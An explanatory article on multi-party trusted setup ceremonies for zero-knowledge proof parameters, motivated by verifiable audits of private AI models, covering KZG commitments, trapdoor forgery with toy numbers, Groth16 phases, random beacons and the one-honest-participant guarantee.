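# Multi-party trusted setup ceremonies and jointly generated parameters for proofs about AI training

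## What are proof parameters, and why can their maker forge proofs?

In a trusted setup ceremony, several people jointly generate the public numbers that a cryptographic proof system needs before anyone can use it. These numbers, called proof parameters, are calculated from a secret, and anyone who holds the secret can make convincing proofs of false statements. Cryptocurrency projects began holding ceremonies in 2016 so that no single person would ever hold the secret. *SoK*, a survey of such setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, lists more than 40. Researchers now build related proof systems for claims about AI models, such as that a model was produced by the training procedure its developer declared. Governments that distrust each other might want to exchange such proofs, since a proof can show that such a claim is true without exposing the model. They would need parameters that neither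 side believes the other can exploit.

### A proof about a private model

Suppose a developer has trained a language model and keeps its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, secret. A regulator wants to know how the model scores on a safety test, but the developer could invent the score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer publish the results with a short fingerprint of the weights and a cryptographic proof that a model with that fingerprint produced those results. In cryptographic terms, the developer is the prover, the regulator is the verifier, and the claim about the score is the statement. The witness is the private data that makes the statement true, here the weights and every intermediate value of the calculation.

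*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for auditing large language models, adds the rule that the developer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. To commit, the developer publishes a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Once the auditor has chosen the sequences, the developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the claimed result. For the operations that the prototype covers, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds to make and less than half a second to check. The proof covers only the finished model, whereas a full proof of training would show that the committed model resulted from a declared training procedure.

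A proof system of this kind must have four properties. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement can always convince the verifier. Soundness means nobody with feasible computing power can get a proof of a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. In the example, the developer cannot swap in other weights or claim a score that the committed weights do not reach. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the weights stay private. Succinctness means the proof's size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the calculation, so a regulator with a laptop can check a claim about a calculation that took a data centre.

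The developer would also like to give a non-interactive proof, a single message that anyone can check later. Wang and colleagues recount that cryptographers have shown non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs are impossible if the prover and verifier start with nothing in common. They must share a string of data in advance (or an idealised hash function that behaves like one). This string is known in the literature as the common reference string, and it is what "proof parameters" means here. Some proof systems can use any random string, but those with the shortest proofs need a string with a particular internal structure, and creating that structure involves a secret.

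### Hidden numbers and the powers of tau

An elliptic-curve group is a large collection of points that anyone can add together. One point serves as the generator, and [x] stands for the sum of x copies of it. Computing [x] from x is quick, but recovering x from [x] is infeasible, so [x] works as a hidden copy of x. All arithmetic on the hidden numbers wraps around at a fixed prime, the size of the group, as hours wrap around at twelve.

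Hidden numbers still permit some arithmetic. Anyone can add [a] and [b] to get [a + b], and anyone can multiply [a] by a known number c to get [ca]. Nobody can combine [a] and [b] into [ab]. Some curves, however, come with a pairing, a function that lets anyone check one multiplication of hidden numbers: given [a], [b], [c] and [d], the pairing shows whether ab equals cd. It works only once in a row, because its output lies in a different group that has no pairing of its own. (Practical pairings take their two inputs from two different groups; the bracket notation here glosses over the difference.)

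The most common structured parameters are the powers of tau. Somebody picks a random secret number τ and publishes the list [1], [τ], [τ²], [τ³], up to some limit [τⁿ]. Making this list requires knowing a secret. Feist (2020) explains in *KZG polynomial commitments* that picking a random point and calling it [τ] would not work, because computing [τ²] requires τ itself.

The list lets anyone evaluate any polynomial of degree up to n at τ, which nobody knows, and get the answer in hidden form. For p(X) = p₀ + p₁X + p₂X² + …, multiplying each published point by the matching coefficient and adding the results gives [p(τ)]. This is useful because any list of numbers, including a model's weights, can serve as the coefficients or values of a polynomial.

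### The KZG commitment, honest and forged

In 2010 Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, turned this into a commitment scheme, now known by their initials as KZG. The commitment to a polynomial p is the single point [p(τ)], which is 48 bytes on the widely used curve BLS12-381, however long the polynomial. A prover who does not know τ cannot later pretend to have committed to a different polynomial, because that polynomial would need to have the same value at τ, and two different polynomials of degree at most n agree at no more than n points. Feist calculates that with n = 2²⁸, the largest setup in existence in 2020, and a group size rounded to 2²⁵⁶, the chance that a prover's chosen points of agreement include τ is about 2 in 10⁶⁹.

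The prover can also open the commitment at one point without revealing the rest. Say the claim is that p(z) = y. If the claim is true, then p(X) − y is zero at X = z, and a polynomial that is zero at z divides evenly by X − z. The prover does the division, calls the quotient q(X), and sends the hidden value of q at τ. This value, w = q(τ), is the opening. The verifier accepts if

p(τ) − y = w(τ − z).

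The pairing can check this equation because every quantity in it is available in hidden form and it contains only one multiplication of hidden numbers. The verifier never learns τ, p or w.

A small example shows the scheme and its weakness. Let all arithmetic wrap around at 101, let τ = 16, and let the polynomial be p(X) = X² + 3. The published powers are [1], [16] and [54], since 16² = 256, which wraps around to 54. The commitment hides 54 + 3 = 57. The true value at z = 2 is p(2) = 7. Dividing X² + 3 − 7 by X − 2 gives q(X) = X + 2, so the opening is 16 + 2 = 18.

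Now suppose the prover wants to claim that p(2) = 9. Dividing X² + 3 − 9 by X − 2 leaves a remainder of −2, so no quotient polynomial exists and the honest method fails. But someone who knows τ can solve the verifier's equation for w without a quotient polynomial, which gives w = (57 − 9)/(16 − 2) = 48/14 ≡ 90 (mod 101).

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, p(τ) | 57 | 57 |
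| Claimed value at z = 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Opening, w | 18 | 90 |
| Left side, p(τ) − y | 57 − 7 = 50 | 57 − 9 = 48 |
| Right side, w(τ − z) | 18 · 14 = 252 = 50 | 90 · 14 = 1260 = 48 |

Both columns pass. In a group of 101 elements, anyone could find τ by trying every possibility, so the example illustrates only the algebra, not the security. Real groups have about 2²⁵⁵ elements, and the verifier would see [57], [18] and [90] as points on a curve that hide these numbers. The pairing would still confirm the equation for both columns.

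Anyone who knows the secret τ can divide by τ − z. The forger takes the hidden commitment, subtracts [9], and multiplies the result by the inverse of 14, which is 65 modulo 101. The forger does not need to know the polynomial, or even that the commitment hides 57, so the same method works on a commitment that somebody else made. The scheme's security against everyone who lacks τ depends on the assumption that they cannot feasibly compute such a hidden inverse from the published powers. Kate and colleagues call this the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption and describe the secret in their scheme as a trapdoor.

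Someone who can forge openings can also forge proofs. Proof systems built on KZG first rewrite the statement as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications that must all be correct. The prover commits to polynomials that contain every value in the calculation, and the statement is true only if certain equations between these polynomials hold. The verifier tests the equations at one random point, using values that the prover opens there. False equations almost never hold at a random point, so honest openings would almost always reveal a false statement. But a prover who knows τ can open the commitments to whatever values make the equations balance. Wang and colleagues note that knowledge of the trapdoor breaks the soundness of every proof system built on the scheme. An AI developer who knew τ could commit to any weights, or to random noise, and "prove" a perfect score on the safety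 test.

### Why a forged proof looks like an honest one

A regulator cannot recognise a forgery by inspecting it, as the example shows. The polynomial r(X) = X² + 72X + 63 also takes the value 57 at τ = 16 modulo 101, and r(2) = 9. An honest prover who had committed to r would have published the commitment 57, claimed the value 9, and computed the opening 90, which are exactly the forger's numbers. For any commitment, point and claimed value, only one opening satisfies the equation, so a forged opening is identical to a genuine one. *How do trusted setups work?* (Buterin, 2022) explains that a person who knows the secret can make one commitment stand for many different polynomials.

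The same holds for complete proofs, by design. To show that a proof reveals nothing about the witness, cryptographers exhibit a simulator, a procedure that produces identical-looking proofs without the witness. If these look the same as real proofs, real proofs cannot contain any private information. A simulator that anybody could run would destroy soundness, so the simulator is given the trapdoor, which real provers lack. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016), the source of the widely used Groth16 system, describes such a simulator. A Groth16 proof consists of three group elements. The honest prover blends fresh randomness into two of them, which makes both completely random, and the verification equation then fixes the third. The simulator picks two elements at random and uses the trapdoor to solve for the third, which works even if the statement is false.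 The two procedures give identical probability distributions, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses.

In Groth's definition of soundness, the cheating prover sees the public parameters but not the trapdoor, so a system can meet the definition and still give no protection against the person who made its parameters.

Detecting a forgery therefore requires evidence from outside the proof, and there is often little of it where people want zero knowledge. Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions, is the standard example. *The Design of the Ceremony*, Electric Coin Company's account of the first Zcash setup in 2016, describes a bug that once let a user create 184 billion bitcoins. Bitcoin's users could notice because every transaction is public. Zcash hides the amounts, so counterfeit coins made with the trapdoor could circulate unseen. An auditor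 of a secret model is in much the same position, because the proof system hides the weights that would contradict a false proof.

The trapdoor lets its holder forge proofs, but it need not let the holder read anyone's secrets. *Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (2021) relies on this property of Groth16 in a design where the party that checks proofs also generates the parameters. That party could fool only itself with forged proofs, and users keep their privacy even if it never destroys the trapdoor. This privacy guarantee holds only if the prover has confirmed that the parameters are well formed, a step that is easy to leave out of an implementation.

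### Why nobody can show that the trapdoor is gone

The obvious remedy is to delete τ once the list of powers exists, since neither proving nor checking ever needs it again. Practitioners call it toxic waste for this reason. The trouble lies in convincing anyone else. The maker of the parameters can prove that the published list really consists of powers of a single number. As Wang and colleagues observe, such a proof rules out malformed parameters but says nothing about whether the maker kept a copy, and digital data can always be copied. (They mention one exotic exception: in certain settings, quantum information makes a proof of deletion possible in theory.)

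Physical precautions don't remove the need to trust the people who generate the parameters. Feist imagines generating them on a computer with no network connection and then burning it, but outsiders would still have to trust that its operator had not built in a hidden channel. The Zcash team did something similar with six participants and filmed parts of it, but Electric Coin Company conceded that the six could have staged the process as a "stage-magic trick" and secretly kept copies.

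Even an honest maker can fail to delete τ. Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, warns that a program's variables often stay in memory after the program has finished with them, and that compilers sometimes remove the instructions meant to erase them because the erased values aren't used again. An intruder could then read τ from the memory of a maker who sincerely swore to have deleted it. Because one person can't prove that they deleted a secret, ceremonies build τ from the secrets of many people, so that an outsider has to trust only that at least one of them deleted theirs.

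### Universal, circuit-specific and transparent parameters

How often the setup must be repeated depends on the proof system. Groth16 uses circuit-specific parameters, which work for only one circuit. In Bottinelli's simplified example, the parameters for the polynomial P(X) = 3X + 1 must include [τ] and [α·P(τ)], where α is another secret. The first value is an ordinary power of tau and can be reused, but the second depends on P, so a different P requires generating and then destroying a new α. A real Groth16 setup builds the whole circuit into the parameters in the same way, using five secret numbers instead of two. This would be inconvenient for auditing AI models. In the design of Liang and colleagues, the circuit depends on the model's architecture and the objective the auditor chooses, so with a system like Groth16, each new architecture and each new kind of test would need a new setup.

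Universal parameters work for any circuit up to a size limit. A system such as PLONK, published in 2019, needs only the powers of tau, from which anyone can publicly compute what a particular circuit requires without any further secrets. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) reports that most widely adopted systems now work this way. However, one leaked tau would compromise every statement that anyone proves with those parameters.

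Transparent proof systems leave no trapdoor to destroy because their parameters come from public randomness, for example from hashing a fixed phrase to group elements. If g and h are two such elements, some number still links them, but nobody has ever known it or can feasibly compute it.

Buterin explains that the hidden structure behind the trapdoor lets a verifier check proofs quickly. One can commit to a polynomial using random, unrelated points instead of the powers of tau. But if somebody doubled just one of those points, the same commitment would stand for a different polynomial, and a previously valid proof should now fail. To notice the change, a verifier has to take every point into account, so the work grows with the length of the polynomial. With powers of tau, each point is τ times the one before it. Changing a single point breaks this pattern, so the verifier can rely on the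 pattern and finish in constant time. The same pattern lets anyone who knows τ forge proofs. Other transparent systems avoid the linear work by different means, but their proofs are somewhat larger or slower to check.

Proof size and checking time were decisive for blockchains, because every computer that follows the chain may have to download and check every proof. A few extra kilobytes or milliseconds per proof are therefore repeated many thousands of times. A Groth16 proof takes three pairings to check and is 192 bytes long on BLS12-381. Its size doesn't grow with the circuit. *Bionetta* (2025), which uses Groth16 to prove that a neural network with public weights has processed a user's biometric data, reports proofs of 320 bytes in its own format, regardless of the network. The setup happens only once. Wang and colleagues consider transparent parameters clearly better for security and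 attribute the popularity of trapdoors solely to the smaller proofs and faster checking. They list as an open problem a transparent polynomial commitment whose proofs have constant size and take constant time to check.

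## How does a ceremony build parameters whose secret nobody knows?

Anyone can change the secret behind a list of powers without knowing it. Suppose the current list is [τ], [τ²], …, [τⁿ]. A newcomer draws a random number r and multiplies [τ] by r to get [rτ], [τ²] by r² to get [r²τ²], and so on up to [rⁿτⁿ]. The result is a list of powers of rτ. Neither the newcomer, who knows only r, nor whoever made the old list, who knows only τ, can compute rτ alone. A ceremony repeats this step with many people.

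### One contribution, step by step

The starting list needs no secrecy at all. Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Lite-PoT*, describe a version in which every element of it is simply the generator, which means that τ = 1. Participants then take turns. In each turn, a participant

1. receives the current list and checks the earlier contributions;
2. draws a random secret r, between 1 and the group size minus 1;
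3. multiplies the i-th element of the list by rⁱ;
4. publishes the new list, with evidence that it is a proper update of the old one;
5. deletes r.

The final τ is the product of every participant's secret. The small example above used τ = 16, with arithmetic wrapping around at 101. Three people could have produced that value as follows.

| Participant | Secret | Hidden (τ, τ²) after the turn |
|---|---|---|
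| Starting list | none | (1, 1) |
| Alice | 7 | (7, 49) |
| Bob | 12 | (84, 87) |
| Carol | 5 | (16, 54) |

Bob multiplies the first point, [7], by 12 and the second, [49], by 12² = 144, which gives [84] and [87]. He never sees the numbers inside the points. Carol does the same with 5 and 25.

Suppose Alice and Carol collude. They know 7 · 5 = 35, so they know τ is 35 times Bob's secret. If Bob's secret is 12, τ is 16, and if it is 38, τ is 17. As Bob's secret runs from 1 to 100, the product takes every non-zero value exactly once, so knowing 35 does not rule out any of these values for τ. Alice and Carol could still try to work out Bob's secret from the published points [7] and [84], but nobody can feasibly do that calculation in a group of realistic size. They are therefore no closer to τ than an outsider. If Bob joins them, the three can compute τ by multiplying their secrets.

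### Three checks on every contribution

Participants may cheat, so others must be able to check a contribution without seeing the secret. *Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) presents a ceremony that runs on a blockchain, and Ng and colleagues describe the three checks it makes on each new list.

The knowledge check stops a participant from discarding everyone else's contributions. Suppose Carol ignores Bob's list and publishes [5] and [25]. This is a valid list of powers, and Carol knows its secret. The rules therefore require her to prove that she knows a number r for which the new first element is r times the old one. Such a number exists, since 71 · 84 = 5 modulo 101, but Carol cannot find it because she has only the point [84], not the number 84.

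Nikolaenko and colleagues use a standard technique, Schnorr's proof, for this check. To prove his honest contribution, which took [7] to [84], Bob draws a second random number, say 20, and publishes 20 · [7] = [39]. A hash function turns the published values into a challenge that Bob cannot choose, say 3. Bob answers with 20 + 3 · 12 = 56. Anyone can now confirm that 56 · [7] equals [39] + 3 · [84], since both come to [89]. The random 20 keeps the answer from revealing Bob's secret, 12. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same [39] could calculate the secret from the difference between the answers, so somebody who doesn't know the secret has almost no chance of passing.

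The structure check confirms that the new list really consists of powers of one number. Bob might have multiplied the second element by something other than 12², and nobody could tell by looking at it. If the list hides the numbers t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, each must be t₁ times the one before:

tᵢ₊₁ · 1 = tᵢ · t₁.

This contains a single multiplication of hidden numbers on each side, so the pairing can test it. Bob's list passes because 84 · 84 = 87 modulo 101. If he had published [90] in place of [87], it would fail. Bingol, in *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters*, restates a 2017 protocol in which the verifier runs this test on every pair of neighbours. That is slow for a list with millions of elements, so Nikolaenko and colleagues combine all the tests into one. The verifier picks a random number ρ and checks that

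(t₁ + ρt₂ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹tₙ) · 1 = (1 + ρt₁ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹tₙ₋₁) · t₁.

In a correct list, each term on the left is τ times the matching term in the bracket on the right, so the equation holds for every ρ. If any pair of neighbours breaks the pattern, the two sides differ by a non-zero polynomial in ρ, and at most n − 1 values of ρ can hide the difference. The verifier would have to hit one of them by chance among roughly 2²⁵⁵. (The full version uses another random number for the elements in the second pairing group.)

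A contribution can pass both of these checks and still ruin the ceremony. If Carol chooses r = 0, every element becomes [0]. She knows r, and the structure is correct because 0 = 0 · 0, but everyone now knows the secret is zero, and Alice's and Bob's contributions no longer affect it. The remaining check therefore rejects any list whose first element is the zero of the group. Real software needs further checks. For example, the *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*, which covers a setup for the Ethereum blockchain, has the coordinator confirm that every element lies in the correct subgroup of the curve, since a curve can also contain points outside the group that the proof system uses.

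These checks need only public data, so anyone with the transcript can repeat them years later. They cannot show that a participant drew r at random or deleted it afterwards.

### The second phase for Groth16

For a universal system such as PLONK, the ceremony can end here. Groth16's circuit-specific parameters depend on more secrets than τ. The ceremony version has three others, α, β and δ. (It omits the fifth secret of the original system.)

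In the first phase, participants produce the powers of τ together with copies of them multiplied by α and by β. Each participant contributes a share of all three secrets. Anyone can then combine the resulting points to match the circuit, which takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers. For the i-th value in the circuit, this gives

βuᵢ(τ) + αvᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ)

in hidden form, where the polynomials uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ record which multiplications the value takes part in. For private values, Groth16 requires this quantity divided by δ. The second phase supplies the division. It starts with δ = 1, and participants again take turns. Each draws a secret d, multiplies [δ] by d, divides all the circuit-specific elements by d, proves knowledge of d and deletes it. Others use pairings to confirm that the participant changed every element by the right factor.

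Honest work in the first phase does not protect the second. Call the three hidden numbers in a Groth16 proof A, B and C. The verifier accepts them if

AB = αβ + S + Cδ,

where S is a hidden number that the verifier calculates from the public part of the statement. Suppose everyone in the second phase colludes, so that they know δ. They can set A = α and B = β, since the parameters contain both in hidden form. The equation then reduces to S + Cδ = 0, and they can compute C = −S/δ from [S] by multiplying it by a known number. This gives an acceptable proof of any statement, true or false, even though nobody has learned τ, α or β. Accordingly, Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues (2021), in *Snarky Ceremonies*, require at least one honest participant in each phase when they prove the protocol secure.

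Dividing the ceremony into phases still saves work, because many projects can share the output of one large first phase. Each project then runs only the second phase for its own circuit.

### From fixed participants to an open queue

Taking turns gives the last participant an advantage. Carol cannot find out τ, but she sees Bob's list before she chooses her own secret. She could try a thousand secrets and publish whichever resulting list she likes best, perhaps one whose first point begins with ten zero bits. The final τ would then be slightly less random than it should be. It is hard to see how this would help anyone forge a proof, but the original security proof for Groth16 assumes that τ is perfectly random, so designers wanted to rule out this bias.

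*Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first protocol for generating parameters of this kind. Everyone commits to their secrets before the first turn, and the protocol is secure even if all participants but one are malicious. It includes an algorithm that lets any bystander check the record of messages. Because of the commitments, the organisers have to fix the list of participants in advance, and everyone must stay available and guard their secret until the end. For the parameters of Zerocash, the academic design behind Zcash, the protocol takes 3n + 3 rounds with n participants (21 rounds for six people) and almost four hours of computation for each of them. If one person drops out, the whole procedure can stop, although the others can see who it was.

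Zcash created its first parameters with a related protocol, which Bowe, Gabizon and Green (2017) published in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK*. The protocol still relied on advance commitments. According to Electric Coin Co.'s *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, participants had to keep custody of their hardware throughout, and only a handful of people could take part.

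The same announcement, by a co-author, introduces the replacement that Bowe, Gabizon and Miers designed in 2017. Participants no longer commit in advance. They arrive, contribute and leave, and the organisers need not know at the start who will come. Anyone who fails to show up loses their turn. This protocol established the two phases described above, in place of three phases with heavy computation between them. Wang and colleagues found that every powers-of-tau ceremony they could identify used a variation of this protocol or of its predecessors. Bowe, Gabizon and Miers added a random beacon to deal with the last participant's advantage.

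### What a random beacon can and cannot do

After the last contribution, the coordinator takes a number b from the beacon and updates the list with it, as a participant would. If the beacon gives b = 9 after Carol's turn, (16, 54) becomes (43, 31), since 16 · 9 = 43 and 54 · 81 = 31 modulo 101. Carol could not foresee the 9 when she chose her secret, so the update removes any pattern she had arranged. If b is equally likely to be any non-zero number, so is the final τ.

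The beacon's number must come from an event after the final contribution, as Bowe (2018) explained in *Randomness Beacon*, a message to the organisers of a Zcash ceremony. A hash of the transcript would not work, because the last participant could calculate it for each candidate secret before choosing one. The organisers must also announce beforehand which event they will use and how they will process it, or they could try several beacons and keep the result they prefer.

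Bowe proposed deriving the beacon from a Bitcoin block that did not exist yet. A miner could try to influence the beacon by discarding blocks that give an unwelcome number, so Bowe suggested hashing the block 2⁴⁰ times in succession. Each hash depends on the previous one, so extra computers don't speed up the calculation, and the miner has to publish or discard the block long before knowing the resulting number. Zcash's 2018 ceremony used 2⁴² iterations, according to Bottinelli.

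The beacon cannot make up for a lack of honest participants, because its output is public and adds no secrecy. If Alice, Bob and Carol all collude, they know 16, can read the beacon's 9, and can calculate τ = 16 · 9 = 43. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to write in passing that a secure beacon keeps the protocol secure even if all the participants are malicious, and to list the protocol in their table as tolerating n corrupt participants out of n. The co-author's announcement of the protocol states that one participant must still be honest.

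The knowledge check, not the beacon, stops a participant from discarding earlier contributions, although Bottinelli's simplified account presents the beacon as the remedy. If Carol had replaced Bob's list with [5] and [25], a beacon output of 9 would make τ equal to 45, and she would still know τ.

### Updatable parameters and the end of the beacon

Once a ceremony of the 2017 kind ends, people who distrust its participants can only hold another one. Kohlweiss and colleagues recount that in 2018 Groth and four co-authors introduced a proof system whose parameters anyone can update at any time. Soundness then requires only one honest person among everyone who has ever contributed. A sceptical verifier can add a contribution and rely on every proof made with the new parameters, though not on proofs from before the update.

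Only some proof systems allow this kind of update. Suppose the parameters include [τ² + τ] but do not give [τ²] separately. An update with the secret r would have to produce [r²τ² + rτ]. The person making it knows r, so they could subtract r times the old element, leaving [(r² − r)τ²], and divide by r² − r to obtain [τ²]. Any way of making the update would therefore reveal the separate parts of the combined element, and the security of Groth16 and many similar systems depends on keeping those parts hidden. In a Groth16 ceremony, participants in the second phase can keep changing δ, but changing τ means returning to the first phase and discarding all the second-phase work. The 2018 system avoided the problem by using only plain powers, but its universal parameters grew with the square of the circuit's size, which made them impractical for large circuits. Later updatable systems, including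 Sonic, Marlin and PLONK, reduced this to roughly the size of the circuit, though their proofs are still larger than Groth16's.

The 2018 work also changed what cryptographers try to prove about a setup. Earlier, they tried to prove that a ceremony gives the same result as a trusted person who picks τ at random, but Carol's small influence is enough to make that false. For an updatable system, they prove directly that someone who took part in the setup, and may have influenced τ, still can't forge proofs. Kohlweiss and colleagues extended this approach to the two phases of Groth16 and showed that the existing ceremony protocol is secure without a beacon. Roughly speaking, if Carol chooses among a million lists, she can make a successful forgery at most about a million times more likely, which still leaves the probability negligible. Bowe had expected such a result in 2018, when he wrote that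 even a totally insecure beacon might not matter but that nobody had had time to write the proof.

In the new proof, a beacon counts as "an additional malicious party", meaning one more contributor whose secret protects nobody. The proof therefore still covers past ceremonies, even if their beacons were poor. Kohlweiss and colleagues also had practical reasons to drop the beacon. Miners can bias a beacon made from a recent block, and some of the better alternatives need specialised hardware or complicated setups of their own.

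Kohlweiss and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier argument for the knowledge check. The 2017 proof showed that nobody could pass the check without knowing the secret, but it considered the check in isolation. In a real ceremony, a cheater has seen the honest participants' proofs and many hidden numbers, and might be able to alter one of those proofs to fit a new contribution. They showed that a slightly modified check withstands this too, in an idealised model where an attacker can produce new group elements only by combining ones already seen.

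### Running a ceremony without a coordinator

In most ceremonies, a coordinator passes the list from one participant to the next and checks each contribution. Bottinelli points out that the coordinator does nothing secret, so anyone can redo the calculations and the role doesn't help anyone forge proofs. But a coordinator can turn people away or claim that their contributions arrived too late, so a dishonest one could admit only accomplices.

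Nikolaenko and colleagues replaced the coordinator with a smart contract, a program run by a blockchain's computers, none of which can change its code alone. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can submit a contribution, and the contract runs the three checks before it accepts the new list. The checks are expensive because every computer that follows the blockchain must repeat the elliptic-curve arithmetic. Ng and colleagues cite a cost of $315 for one contribution to a list of only 1,024 powers.

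*Lite-PoT*, designed by Ng and colleagues, lowers the cost by postponing the structure check. The contract verifies that the contributor knows r but accepts the list without checking its structure. Anyone who finds an error can send the contract a fraud proof, and the contract then returns to the last valid list. A fraud proof can be short because a malformed list must contain a specific place where the pattern breaks. Ng and colleagues report that this allows lists about 16 times longer than before, up to 2¹⁵ powers with one transaction per contribution. They also let an untrusted operator merge many contributions into a single update with one short proof, so the cost on the blockchain no longer depends on the number of contributors. The drawback is that the list's structure is certain only if somebody checks it. The lists are also still about 8,000 times shorter than the setup with 2²⁸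 powers that existed in 2020, so these designs suit small parameters for now.

When the list is long, one contribution can take hours while everybody else waits. Pruden and Matlala's account of setup protocols describes a way to reduce the wait, called optimistic pipelining. The organisers cut the list into segments, and several participants work on different segments at once. They can contribute in any order because the product is the same. The verifier checks knowledge of the secret for every segment but can leave the structure check until the end. Wang and colleagues also list a 2022 protocol in which the number of rounds grows only with the square root of the number of participants.

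Hassan and Rouhani (2026), in *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation*, propose holding repeated ceremonies with no coordinator. The participants are sequencers, the computers that order transactions on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and records the results on a main blockchain. For each round, the network randomly selects some sequencers to generate entirely new parameters. In one version a smart contract directs them, and in another the sequencers vote on every contribution. In simulations on a single machine, with lists of 2⁸ to 2¹² powers, the average ceremony took between 47 and 99 seconds with six participants and between 113 and 275 seconds with twelve, even though some participants disconnected or submitted invalid contributions on purpose.

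Replacing the parameters frequently limits the damage if every participant in one round colludes, because the next round starts afresh. But it also discards the protection that earlier honest participants gave. One honest contribution to updatable parameters protects all later versions, whereas parameters that are replaced need a new honest participant each round, from a much smaller group.

Hassan and Rouhani's account of the commitments also contains a contradiction. Each participant publishes a hash of their secret before the contributions begin, as in the 2015 protocol. Hassan and Rouhani write that participants delete their secrets immediately after contributing and never expose them, but also that participants reveal the committed values at the end so that others can verify them. If participants revealed their secrets, anyone could multiply them to obtain τ. A safe version would have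 each participant prove that their contribution matches their commitment without revealing the secret.

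## What exactly does one honest participant guarantee?

One honest participant is enough to stop everyone else from finding τ or forging proofs, even if the other n − 1 participants are malicious and share everything they know. Many other protocols for joint computation need an honest majority. Nobody has to know which participant was honest. The guarantee does depend on the hardness assumptions behind the curve, because if those fail, an honest participant cannot stop somebody from calculating τ directly from the published points.

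Kohlweiss and colleagues define the guarantee for Groth16 as a game in which the attacker runs the ceremony. The attacker can start from any list and contribute any number of times. The attacker can also choose a list for an honest participant to update, and discard the result after seeing it. Each phase must pass the public checks, and its final chain must contain at least one honest update. The attacker wins by getting the verifier to accept a proof of a statement for which the attacker knows no witness. This includes any proof of a false statement, since a false statement has no witness. They prove that no feasible attacker wins with more than negligible probability, in the idealised model described above and assuming that nobody can feasibly recover a number from its hidden powers. They did not model honest participants running second phases for several circuits at once, although many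 projects build on the same first phase.

### Why one unknown factor is enough

In the earlier example, every non-zero value of τ remained possible even though Alice and Carol colluded. More generally, if the honest participant's secret h is equally likely to be any non-zero number, and the others chose their secrets without any information about h, then τ is also equally likely to be any non-zero number.

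This is the core of the proof, but later participants see the points that hide the powers of h before they choose their own secrets. Cryptographers therefore also show that anyone who could use those points to forge proofs could solve a problem they believe is infeasible.

The KZG example shows how. Suppose that Alice and Carol, whose secrets multiply to 35, could open the commitment 57 at z = 2 both to the true value, 7, and to the false value, 9. The openings w and w′ would be 18 and 90. Subtracting one verification equation from the other gives

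(w − w′)/(y′ − y) = 1/(τ − z).

In numbers, (18 − 90)/(9 − 7) = −36 ≡ 65 (mod 101), which is indeed the inverse of 16 − 2. Alice and Carol would see the openings only as points, but they could do the same calculation on the points and obtain [1/(τ − 2)]. Since τ is 35 times Bob's secret h, they could then multiply the result by 35:

35/(35h − 2) = 1/(h − 2/35) = 1/(h − 52).

Alice and Carol would now have the hidden inverse of h − 52, calculated from Bob's hidden powers and numbers they chose. The strong Diffie–Hellman assumption rules this out. The last step works only because Alice and Carol know the number 35, which is why the proof needs every participant to show that they know their secret.

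### What "honest" means in practice

The mathematical model assumes that an honest participant follows the instructions and that the secret then disappears. In practice, a participant has to meet several conditions for that to happen, and good intentions do not guarantee any of them.

| Condition | Example of a failure | Can the transcript confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The secret is random | A faulty generator can produce only 2³² different numbers | No |
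| Nobody else obtains the secret | Malware copies it during the calculation | No |
| The participant deletes the secret | A copy remains in memory or in a backup | No |
| The final chain includes the contribution | The coordinator continues from an earlier list | Yes |
| The verifier uses the final parameters | The verifier's software contains an earlier list | Only in part |

The transcript can help an attacker exploit bad randomness. It shows that Bob turned [7] into [84], so anyone who suspects his random number generator is flawed can multiply [7] by each number it might have produced until they get [84]. Bottinelli warns that a flawed generator could make the calculation worthless even if all the participants behaved honestly.

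Pruden and Matlala argue that with many independent participants, the chance that all of them are dishonest becomes negligible. Independence matters more than the number of people. If ten participants each independently have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if there is also a 1% chance that their shared software leaks every secret, the ceremony fails at least 1% of the time, however many people join. Bottinelli therefore recommends that participants use programs written independently in different languages, or at least run the same program on different kinds of processor.

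Governments can also pressure participants. Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, ask who would take part in a joint setup and why anyone should trust them. They cite the documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 as evidence that companies had helped the US National Security Agency subvert cryptography, either willingly or under court order. Such an order could force a participant to keep the secret or hand it over if it came before the contribution, but not after the participant had successfully deleted the secret. Wang and colleagues also note that τ stays safe if somebody corrupts the honest participant later.

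Bob can check that the ceremony used his contribution by finding his own proof in the transcript and confirming that every later list is a valid update of the one before it. Kohlweiss and colleagues point out that he can ignore everything before his turn, because the guarantee holds whatever list the chain started from. Other people can repeat these checks, but they need a signed or public statement from Bob to know that the contribution under his name was his.

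The verifier must also use the right parameters. If the verifier's software contained Alice's list, (7, 49), instead of the final one, (16, 54), Alice could forge proofs that this verifier would accept, even if Bob and Carol had been honest. Anyone can compare the parameters in published software with those at the end of the transcript. For Groth16, they must also recompute the step that combined the first phase's output to match the circuit. But a transcript cannot show which software a particular verifier runs.

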